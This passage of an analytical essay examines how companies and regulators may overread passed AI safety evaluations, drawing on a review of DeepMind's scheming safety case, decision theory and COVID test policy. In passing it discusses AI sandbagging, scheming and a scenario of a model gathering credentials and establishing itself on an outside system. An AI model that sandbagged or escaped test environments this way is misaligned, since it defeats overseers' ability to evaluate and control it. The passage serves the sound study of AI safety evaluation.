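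The reviewers' last objection was that DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests. Engineers in other safety-critical industries combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience and checks on how a system was built. According to the reviewers, developers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of about one in a billion, which testing alone cannot establish. This standard is fair if DeepMind's case has to rule out severe harm with very high confidence. It is less relevant to whether the tests are useful for decisions where more risk is acceptable.

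### How far the review supports its criticism

Much of the dispute is about how broad DeepMind's claim is. In its paper's abstract, DeepMind called such models "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. In a diagram of the argument, it said the model "could not" cause severe harm even if misaligned, without limiting this to scheming. Someone who read only the diagram would draw a stronger conclusion from the same test results than someone who read the abstract.

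The reviewers also argued that severe harm does not require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion if nobody is hurt. Both incidents were accidents, so they count against the broad claim in the diagram more than against the narrower claim about scheming.

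In April 2026, the reviewers published an imagined scenario in which a researcher tests a model in an environment that accidentally has internet access, and the model collects credentials and establishes itself on an outside system. They thought this could happen without stealth or situational awareness. The scenario looked realistic by July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. DeepMind's evaluations could have been entirely accurate without covering this danger.

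DeepMind and the reviewers largely agree about what could be wrong with the tests but disagree about how much it matters. DeepMind's original safety case listed many of the weaknesses the reviewers later raised, including narrow tests and possible sandbagging, and concluded that its argument would still hold in the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had an opportunity to comment on a draft, but the reviewers describe no direct reply to their criticisms.

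The reviewers wanted no credible doubt to remain that could change the conclusion. A passed test of unknown reliability could never meet that standard by itself. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for confirmation that it was safe. This approach is good at finding gaps but poor at estimating how dangerous the model is, and the reviewers did not claim that severe harm would occur.

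The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research, so the review also does not prove that the company read too much into its tests when it made that decision.

For future reviews, they recommend that outsiders form their own view of the risks and the evidence before reading the developer's. A reviewer who starts with the company's conclusion may look for reasons to accept it. The EU code has no such rule for officials, who receive the test results and the company's justification in the same report.

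### Testing whether the decision maker understands

A good safety case helps only if the person who relies on it understands it. In August 2026, some of the people behind the review proposed a way to check this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They worry that companies now make decisions under great time pressure, and that AI can write convincing safety documents that no person has fully understood.

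Under one proposal, the decision maker writes a *Personal Understanding Statement*, in which they claim to understand enough to make a particular decision. They must support this claim for four subjects: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each subject, they show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

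These abilities are easier to picture with a concrete test. In the worked example, a pass lowered the probability of danger from 10% to 4.5%. An examiner could ask the decision maker questions like these:

| Ability | Possible question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | What does the pass tell you? | Danger is about half as likely as before, but still possible |
| Reason | What if half of such models were dangerous? | The same pass would leave a 30% chance of danger |
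| Predict | What if evaluators gave the model better tools? | Its score could rise above the threshold |
| Challenge | How could a dangerous model have passed? | The test may have left out the task that would expose it |
| Revise | What if the test catches only 30% of dangerous models? | The chance of danger is 7.6%, not 4.5% |

Medical research supports testing people's understanding instead of asking them whether they understand. Whiting and colleagues describe GPs who said they understood measures such as sensitivity but mostly could not define them. The questions also need to cover more than definitions, because most people in the Australian trial of COVID-19 tests remembered the sensitivity they had read but did not use it in their estimates.

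Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to see how well it worked under much greater uncertainty. They found that they could write suitable tests for all four subjects and all five abilities, but they have not yet given the tests to anyone. The work also led them to change the safety argument, the system and the decision.

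The tests therefore have an unknown miss rate of their own, because a decision maker might prepare for the questions and still read the next evaluation badly. Musolff and Zimmermann's experiment suggests that people who answer correctly in an interview may not apply that answer when they make a decision. Better understanding also would not stop a company from releasing a model for commercial reasons, but it would make it harder for the company to say later that nobody had understood the risk.

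### Measuring how people read AI test results

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk comes closer to measuring how people read AI evaluations. The institute asked experts how a given test result would change their forecasts. That result flagged a risk, so the answers don't show how much the same experts would have lowered their forecasts after a pass.

Researchers could extend this method to passes, even for a test whose miss rate nobody knows. A forecaster's estimate before the test should equal the average of their estimates after a flag and after a pass, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 1%, thinks there is a 20% chance that the model will be flagged, and would raise the estimate to 3% after a flag. To be consistent, the estimate after a pass has to be 0.5%:

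1% = 20% × 3% + 80% × 0.5%

If the forecaster instead said 0.1%, the answers would contradict each other, possibly because the forecaster read too much into the pass. Epstein and Halevy used a similar check in an urn experiment. The check would catch only some mistakes, because a forecaster could give consistent answers while assuming the wrong miss rate.

The three sets of rules will not supply this information, because none requires officials to state a probability before and after they read an evaluation. Morgan and colleagues asked clinicians for both probabilities, so they could work out how much weight the clinicians gave a negative X-ray.

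People also judge AI systems from their own experience, and each good experience can act as an informal passed test. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* for a growing gap between how much people rely on AI and how much reliance is justified. They suggest that repeated good experiences increase reliance too quickly, and that serious failures may be too rare to correct it. If a system fails badly once in 1,000 uses on average, a person who uses it 200 times has an 82% chance of seeing no serious failure.

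Kasneci and Kasneci offer this as a hypothesis and do not measure how common it is. They cite experiments in which people often accepted incorrect advice from AI, and explanations did not reliably prevent this. Those experiments concern trust in an AI's answers, and people may be more sceptical of a company's safety report. Still, an official who uses the same model every day without trouble could find a pass more convincing than the test justifies.

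### Whether test-based regulation gives false assurance

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators should not rely on benchmarks at all, because approval based on them will certify unsafe systems. They compare AI tests with crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of crashes well enough to expect that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds. Nobody has a similar theory for predicting how an AI model will behave outside its tests.

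To support this argument, they gave 11 language models 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions that differed only in details such as capitalization or the wording of the introduction. Some models refused one version and answered another. The safety score varied between versions by at least five percentage points for most models and by as much as 20 for one. Chance alone does not explain the variation, because 24% of the comparisons between versions were statistically significant for the typical model, and chance would produce about 5%.

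The experiment shows that a single score can be misleading, especially for a model close to a threshold. The researchers compared different versions of a test and did not measure behaviour after release, so the experiment does not show whether benchmark results predict real use. The models were also small, and the test measured whether they refused requests, not whether they had a dangerous ability. Regulators could reduce the risk of relying on a misleading score if they required several versions of each question and looked at the worst score.

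Supporters of current regulation can reply that officials already treat tests as one input among several, and the EU code supports them. Companies that sign it must consider past incidents, model how harm could occur, run open-ended tests, apply the safety margin and monitor the model after release. They must also use outside evaluators unless the model qualifies for the exemption for "similarly safe" models or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The criticism that tests give false assurance applies more to the exemption, since benchmark scores are one of its main conditions.

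In California and New York, passing a safety test does not earn a model official approval. The published summaries could still give false assurance, because they need not mention how the tests might have failed. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a related problem with AI-written text, in which a polished document leaves out how uncertain the evidence behind it is. A company could do the same by summarizing a doubtful evaluation with only the statement that its model stayed below a threshold.

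Stanovsky and colleagues propose replacing benchmark-based rules with human oversight for high-risk uses and warnings for low-risk ones. These measures have unknown miss rates too. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case pointed out that human supervisors get tired, face time pressure and trust automated systems too readily. As for warnings, the extra sentence in the UK trial of COVID-19 messages left fewer people falsely certain but did not detectably change the precautions they planned to take.

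An official who treats a test as one input among several may still give it the wrong weight, because the other inputs may share its weaknesses. For example, an outside evaluator may use the company's own tasks and tools. An official who mistakes the two results for independent evidence will read too much into them. An outside evaluation is more informative when the evaluators choose different tasks and methods, because they may catch a danger that the company's tests would miss every time.

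## What misreading a pass does to the value of testing

Misreading a passed test does harm only when someone acts on the mistake. The *realized value of testing* is the expected loss without the test minus the expected loss with it, given how people actually respond to the results. If this value is negative, decision makers would have been better off without the test, even if the test was free.

Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, defines almost the same quantity for people who may have the wrong prior, misjudge a test's error rates or update incorrectly. Braghieri assumes that these people act on their own beliefs, but calculates the consequences from the true probabilities. Nobody knows the true probabilities for most AI tests, but Braghieri notes that the beliefs of an outside observer who follows Bayes' rule can replace them. In the worked example,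 this means using the average sensitivity of 60%.

### The worked example with costs

Out of 1,000 models in the example, the test passes 40 dangerous and 855 harmless ones on average and flags the other 60 dangerous and 45 harmless ones. Suppose safeguards cost a company 1 unit per model and prevent all harm, while a dangerous model without safeguards causes harm worth 30 units. Without a test, the company should keep the safeguards, because it loses 1 unit per model with them and an average of 3 without them.

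After a pass, the probability of danger is 4.5%, so a release without safeguards would cause expected harm of 1.34. A company that reads the pass correctly still keeps its safeguards, and the test is worth nothing to it. A company that assumes a sensitivity of 90% puts the danger at 1.2% and drops them. It pays for safeguards on the 10.5% of models that the test flags, and suffers the harm from the 4% of models that are dangerous and pass:

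10.5% × 1 + 4% × 30 = 1.305

The free test is therefore worth 1 − 1.305, or −0.305, to this company.

If the harm is 15 instead of 30, the company should still keep its safeguards without a test. After a pass, the expected harm is only 0.67, so it should drop them. Its loss falls to 0.705, so the test is worth 0.295. The company that overreads the pass makes the same decision, so it gains just as much.

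| How the company reads a pass | Its estimate of danger after a pass | Value of the test if harm costs 15 | Value of the test if harm costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 4.5% | 0.295 | 0 |
| Assumes 90% sensitivity | 1.2% | 0.295 | −0.305 |
| Assumes 30% sensitivity | 7.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the pass | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The company's *decision threshold* is the probability of danger at which keeping and dropping the safeguards have the same expected cost. It is 6.7% if harm costs 15 and 3.3% if harm costs 30. Assuming 90% sensitivity leads the company to the wrong choice only if harm costs 30. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) builds on the principle that information is useful only if it influences choices.

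A partial correction may therefore achieve nothing. The distrustful reader in the earlier example based on Noor and Yang put the danger after a pass at 3.1%. That is much closer to 4.5% than 1.2% is, but still below the 3.3% threshold, so this reader would drop the safeguards and lose the same 0.305.

The loss of 0.305 is an average over the two possible sensitivities. If the sensitivity is 90%, the company that drops its safeguards gains 0.565 from the test, and if it is 30%, the company loses 1.175. Half of such companies would turn out to be right about the test, which could make their assumption look reasonable.

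These figures also show the value of measuring the test's sensitivity. If harm costs 30, a company that knew the sensitivity would drop its safeguards after a pass from the 90% test and keep them after a pass from the 30% test. It would gain 0.565 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of about 0.28, whereas the test is worth nothing to a company that doesn't know the sensitivity.

Braghieri also separates the loss caused by a test's weakness from the loss caused by misreading it. A perfect test would be worth 0.9 in the example, because the company would pay for safeguards only on the 10% of models that need them. If harm costs 30, the company that overreads passes falls short of this by 1.205, of which 0.9 comes from the test's weakness and 0.305 from the misreading.

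### Why free information should never hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that people who update correctly never do worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before they decide. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Without the evidence, a person must choose one action whatever the result would have been. With it, they can choose a different action for each result or the same action every time, so their best plan with the evidence can't be worse than their best single action without it. The table shows this for harm that causes a loss of 30, with losses averaged over all models.

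| | Loss if the company keeps safeguards | Loss if it drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Models that the test flags | 0.105 | 1.800 |
| Models that pass | 0.895 | 1.200 |
| All models | 1.000 | 3.000 |

Someone who updates correctly picks the smaller number in each of the first two rows. These two numbers add up to 1, which is no worse than the smaller total in the last row. The company that overreads a pass picks 1.200 in the second row because it believes this number is only 0.300. The proof fails here because it assumes that people choose the action that is actually best after each result.

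Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, states this assumption explicitly, requiring the decision maker to be certain that they will update correctly and then choose the best action. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, cite Geanakoplos (1989) on mistakes that can make the theorem fail, including wishful thinking, forgetfulness and taking a signal at face value. A company that takes a pass at face value would not notice the problem. It would value the test at 0.565 and so would willingly pay 0.5 for it, although the test makes the company worse off even when it is free.

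Morris and Shin (1997), in *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty*, studied decision makers who know the prior but not the true error rates of an experiment. They showed that the experiment's value can be negative, and found the exact condition under which it is valuable for every decision. When there are two possible states and two possible results, Braghieri's version of the condition requires the person's belief after each result to lie between the true prior and the correct posterior. The company that puts the danger at 1.2% after a pass violates this condition, because its belief is below the correct posterior of 4.5%.

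### What the company would have done without the test

The realized value of a test also depends on what the decision maker would have done without it. Braghieri notes that a test can be worth more to someone with mistaken beliefs than to someone with correct ones, because it can correct a bad prior. Suppose a company thinks that only 2% of such models are dangerous, but the true figure is 10%, and each harm is a loss of 30. Without a test, the company would release every model without safeguards and lose 3 on average. If it reads the test's error rates correctly, a flag raises its estimate that a model is dangerous to about 20%, and it adds safeguards. Its average loss falls to 1.305, so the test is worth 1.695.

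This company behaves the same way as the one that lost 0.305 from testing, using safeguards only after a flag. The test helps this company and hurts the other because they would have acted differently without it. An outsider who sees a company release a model after a pass therefore needs to know what the company would have done without the test to judge whether the test did harm.

Mistakes can also cancel out. Roel and Staab (2021), in *The benefits of being misinformed*, analyse how incorrect beliefs about the world and misperceived information affect the value of experiments, separately and together. In the example, suppose harm is a loss of 15 and a company wrongly believes that 20% of models are dangerous. If it reads a pass correctly, it lowers its estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous to 9.5%, keeps its safeguards and gains nothing from the test. If it also wrongly assumes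 that the test has 90% sensitivity, it lowers its estimate to 2.6%, drops the safeguards and gains the full 0.295. Teaching this company the test's true sensitivity without correcting its prior would make its decisions worse.

### Why overreaction is more dangerous than underreaction

von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, compare the two mistakes by imagining an adversary who wants a person to lose as much as possible. Both start with the same prior, and the person privately sees a test result. The adversary doesn't see the result but knows how the person interprets each possible one. The adversary then offers one or more deals, and the person accepts at most one.

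von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that someone who overreacts to even one result can lose any amount on average. Someone who underreacts to every result, so that each new belief lies between the prior and the correct posterior, can't lose anything on average.

The worked example shows why overreaction is so costly. Suppose the adversary offers a deal that pays 1 if the model is harmless and costs 40 if it is dangerous. After a pass, a person who puts the danger at 1.2% expects to gain about 0.53 and accepts. With the correct probability of 4.5%, they should expect to lose about 0.83. They refuse after a flag, so their average loss over all models is:

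4% × 40 − 85.5% × 1 = 0.745

If the adversary multiplies both payments by 1,000, the person still accepts and loses 745.

Underreaction can also lead someone to accept a bad deal. Suppose a person puts the probability of danger after a pass at 7.6%, when it should be 4.5%, and the adversary offers to pay them 15 if the model is dangerous in return for 1 if it is harmless. The person accepts, although the deal loses on average at 4.5%. Accepting after a pass loses them 0.255, averaged over all models. But they accept only because their belief has stayed too close to the initial 10%, at which the deal was attractive. The deal is even more attractive after a flag, when accepting gains them 0.855 on the same basis, so they gain 0.6 overall.

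This works for any single deal. If a deal is attractive at the prior, an underreacting person who refuses it after a result is right to do so, because the correct posterior is even further from the prior than their belief. If the deal is unattractive at the prior and they accept it after a result, they are right to accept it for the same reason. von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend the proof to any number of deals.

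The theorem rests on strong assumptions, including that the person starts with the correct prior. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer note that someone with a wrong prior always overreacts to one of the two results of a simple test, so the guarantee does not apply to a company that badly misjudges how common dangerous models are. The result about overreaction also requires a technical condition on the correct posteriors. When a model can only be dangerous or harmless, that condition limits the test to two possible results, which excludes tests with several grades.

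Unlimited losses also require an adversary who can raise the stakes without limit. In the worked example, the cost of safeguards limits the damage. The company that assumes 90% sensitivity loses at most about 2.6 compared with a correct reader, which happens when harm costs about 86. Above that level, a 1.2% chance of danger is enough for it to keep its safeguards. The company that assumes 30% sensitivity loses at most about 0.37, which happens when harm costs just over 13. The largest loss from overreading is still about seven times the largest loss from underreading, but which mistake leads to larger losses in practice depends on the decisions companies face.

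A cautious reader can often get the full benefit of a test. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach, 2021) describes people whose new belief is a weighted average of their prior and the correct posterior, and suggests this may be a cautious response to information of uncertain reliability. If the loss from harm is 15, such a reader drops the safeguards after a pass if they give the prior a weight below about 40%. With a weight of 50%, they put the probability of danger at 7.2%, keep the safeguards and gain nothing from the test.

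### When more information makes a cautious reader worse off

Someone who underreacts to test results never does worse with a test than without one, but they can do worse with a more informative test than with a less informative one. Someone who updates correctly does at least as well with the more informative test, whatever decision they face, according to a theorem that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One test is more informative than another in this sense if adding random noise to the first test's results could reproduce the second's.

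*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example in which this fails. An action gains 20 in a good state and loses 30 in a bad one, so it is worth taking only if the chance of the good state is above 60%. The person starts with a prior of 50% and always moves halfway to the correct posterior.

| Result | How often it occurs | Correct chance of the good state | Person's belief | Takes the action |
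|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple test: bad | 1/3 | 0% | 25% | No |
| Simple test: promising | 2/3 | 75% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Detailed test: bad | 1/3 | 0% | 25% | No |
| Detailed test: fairly promising | 1/3 | 62.5% | 56.25% | No |
| Detailed test: very promising | 1/3 | 87.5% | 68.75% | Yes |

The detailed test splits the simple test's "promising" result in two. The person gains 5 on average with the simple test but only 4.58 with the detailed one, because they wrongly refuse to act on the fairly promising result. Similarly, a cautious official might make slightly worse decisions with a graded evaluation report than with a single verdict.

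Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the correct posterior in the same way whatever the test, only Bayes' rule guarantees that more information never hurts and that extra information always helps with some decision. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) concludes that when people do not follow Bayes' rule, a test's value to them generally can't be used to rank tests by informativeness. The exception is a class of "divisible" rules that work much like Bayes' rule.

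If there are only two states, some other updating rules satisfy the weaker condition that more information never hurts. People who follow these rules avoid beliefs close to certainty. For example, someone might update correctly but never let their estimate of danger fall below 4%. They would sometimes ignore excellent evidence of safety, but a more informative test would never make their decisions worse on average.

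A floor like this could also restrain a company that overreads passes. In the worked example, any floor between 3.3% and 6.7%, such as 4%, would make the company that believes the risk is 1.2% keep its safeguards when harm costs 30 and drop them when it costs 15, which is right in both cases. But the floor is hard to choose without knowing how good the test is, because a floor that is too low has no effect and one that is too high makes every pass useless.

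The person who reports a result can also protect the reader by leaving out details. In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) considers a hospital that must report a test result to a patient prone to pessimistic conclusions. The hospital can achieve the best possible outcome only if it can group results into categories that lead the patient to the right action without losing any of the information's value. In the worked example, if harm causes a loss of 30, an evaluator could do this by not telling the company that overreads a pass whether its model passed, since the company should keep its safeguards either way. If harm causes a loss of 15, hiding the result would lose the gain of 0.295. Braghieri finds that biased reading is hardest to correct in this way for the decisions where information is most valuable.

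### Whether an inaccurate test can be worse than none

The same problem arose during the COVID-19 pandemic. The UK Department of Health and Social Care wrote in its testing strategy that "an unreliable test is worse than no test". The government still used rapid tests widely, although a pilot in Liverpool had found that they missed over half of infections in people without symptoms. *Sense and sensitivity* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2021) examines whether that decision could be justified.

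The case against such a test is that infected people who test negative may relax their precautions and infect others. The same argument applies to an AI company that would have kept its safeguards without the test but drops them after a pass. The test does more harm than good only if the damage from the cases it misses exceeds the benefit from the cases it catches and from any precautions that people rightly drop. This happens in the worked example when the loss from harm is 30 and the company assumes 90% sensitivity.

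The Liverpool figures show how much false reassurance it would take for a test to do more harm than good. Among 3,026 people who took both a rapid test and a more accurate PCR test, the PCR test found 45 infections. The rapid test caught 22 of these, missed 23 and gave only two false alarms. Suppose that each infected person would have infected the same number of others without the rapid test, and that the 22 who tested positive isolated and infected nobody. The 23 missed people would then have had to infect 96% more people than they would have without the test to cancel out the infections it prevented. If isolation prevented only half of the infections those 22 would have caused, an increase of 48% would have been enough.

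The missed cases may also have been less dangerous than the detected ones. The rapid test caught 85.7% of infections in people with the most virus. Pugh and colleagues note that its low sensitivity would matter less if these people were also the most infectious, but the evidence for this was incomplete. In AI testing, the missed cases could instead be the more dangerous ones, if the most capable models are also the best at sandbagging.

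Pugh and colleagues suggest using positive results to add restrictions but not negative results to lift them. Health authorities could tell people that a positive result confirms an infection and a negative result is inconclusive. Officials in Liverpool moved in this direction by pausing a plan to admit care home visitors who tested negative on a rapid test. Pugh and colleagues conclude that an insensitive test may be ethical if officials use it mainly to find infections, if it finds them cost-effectively, and if other measures prevent widespread false reassurance.

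They also acknowledge that this policy is hard to explain and might make people less willing to take a test. An AI company could also become less willing, since a voluntary test that can only lead to more safeguards offers it little commercial benefit.

### Using flags but not passes

In the worked example, a company that follows this advice keeps its safeguards after every result. Its loss is 1 with or without the test, so the test is worth nothing. For a company that overreads passes, following the advice reduces the loss by 0.305 when harm causes a loss of 30 and increases it by 0.295 when harm causes a loss of 15. If the company faced both situations equally often, the advice would reduce its loss by an average of only 0.005 per model. For a company that reads passes correctly, the advice would make no difference in the first situation and would increase the loss by 0.295 in the second.

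Flags have no value here because the safeguards already prevent all harm. They become useful when the company can respond to them by preventing more harm. Suppose the safeguards prevent only 90% of a harm that costs 30, and the company can prevent all of it by withholding the model at a cost of 2. Without a test, the company keeps its safeguards and loses 1.3 on average. If it withholds the models that the test flags and keeps its safeguards on the rest, its average loss falls to 1.225, so the test is worth 0.075. If it withholds the flagged models but drops the safeguards on those that pass, its average loss rises to 1.41, so the test is worth −0.11.

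The company could instead require two passes before it drops its safeguards. A second run may catch a dangerous model that the first missed, and two passes lower the probability of danger to 3.0%. With fully effective safeguards, the pair of runs is worth about 0.09 if harm costs 30 and 0.46 if it costs 15, even to a company that assumes 90% sensitivity. However, if the second run always repeats the first result, the company again loses 0.305 when harm costs 30.

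Some people may be unwilling to average the two possible sensitivities because they have no basis for treating them as equally likely. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) describes several rules for such cases, including choosing the policy with the best worst-case expected result. In the example, the worst case is a sensitivity of 30%, and dropping safeguards after a pass would then lead to a loss of 2.175 if harm costs 30 and 1.125 if it costs 15. Both losses are above 1, so the company would always keep its safeguards, as it would if it used only flags.

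Another rule is to minimize the largest *regret*, the difference between a policy's result and the best result possible under the true probabilities. If harm costs 15, always keeping the safeguards could cost the company up to 0.715 more than necessary, while dropping them after a pass could cost at most 0.125 more. If harm costs 30, these figures are 0.565 and 1.175. A company that follows this rule drops its safeguards after a pass in the first case and keeps them in the second. A correct reader who uses the average sensitivity makes the same decisions, but this rule doesn't require the company to assign a probability to either possible sensitivity.

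Using only flags is also less cautious than it sounds if the company chooses its default precautions expecting to run the test. When harm costs 8, a company with no test would release its models without safeguards, because the expected harm of 0.8 is less than the cost of the safeguards. Adding safeguards after a flag is then an improvement worth 0.375 per model. When harm costs 30, an untested model should have safeguards. A company that leaves them off until a test flags the model could say that it adds precautions after flags, but it treats every model the same way as a company that removes them after passes, and its loss is also 1.305.
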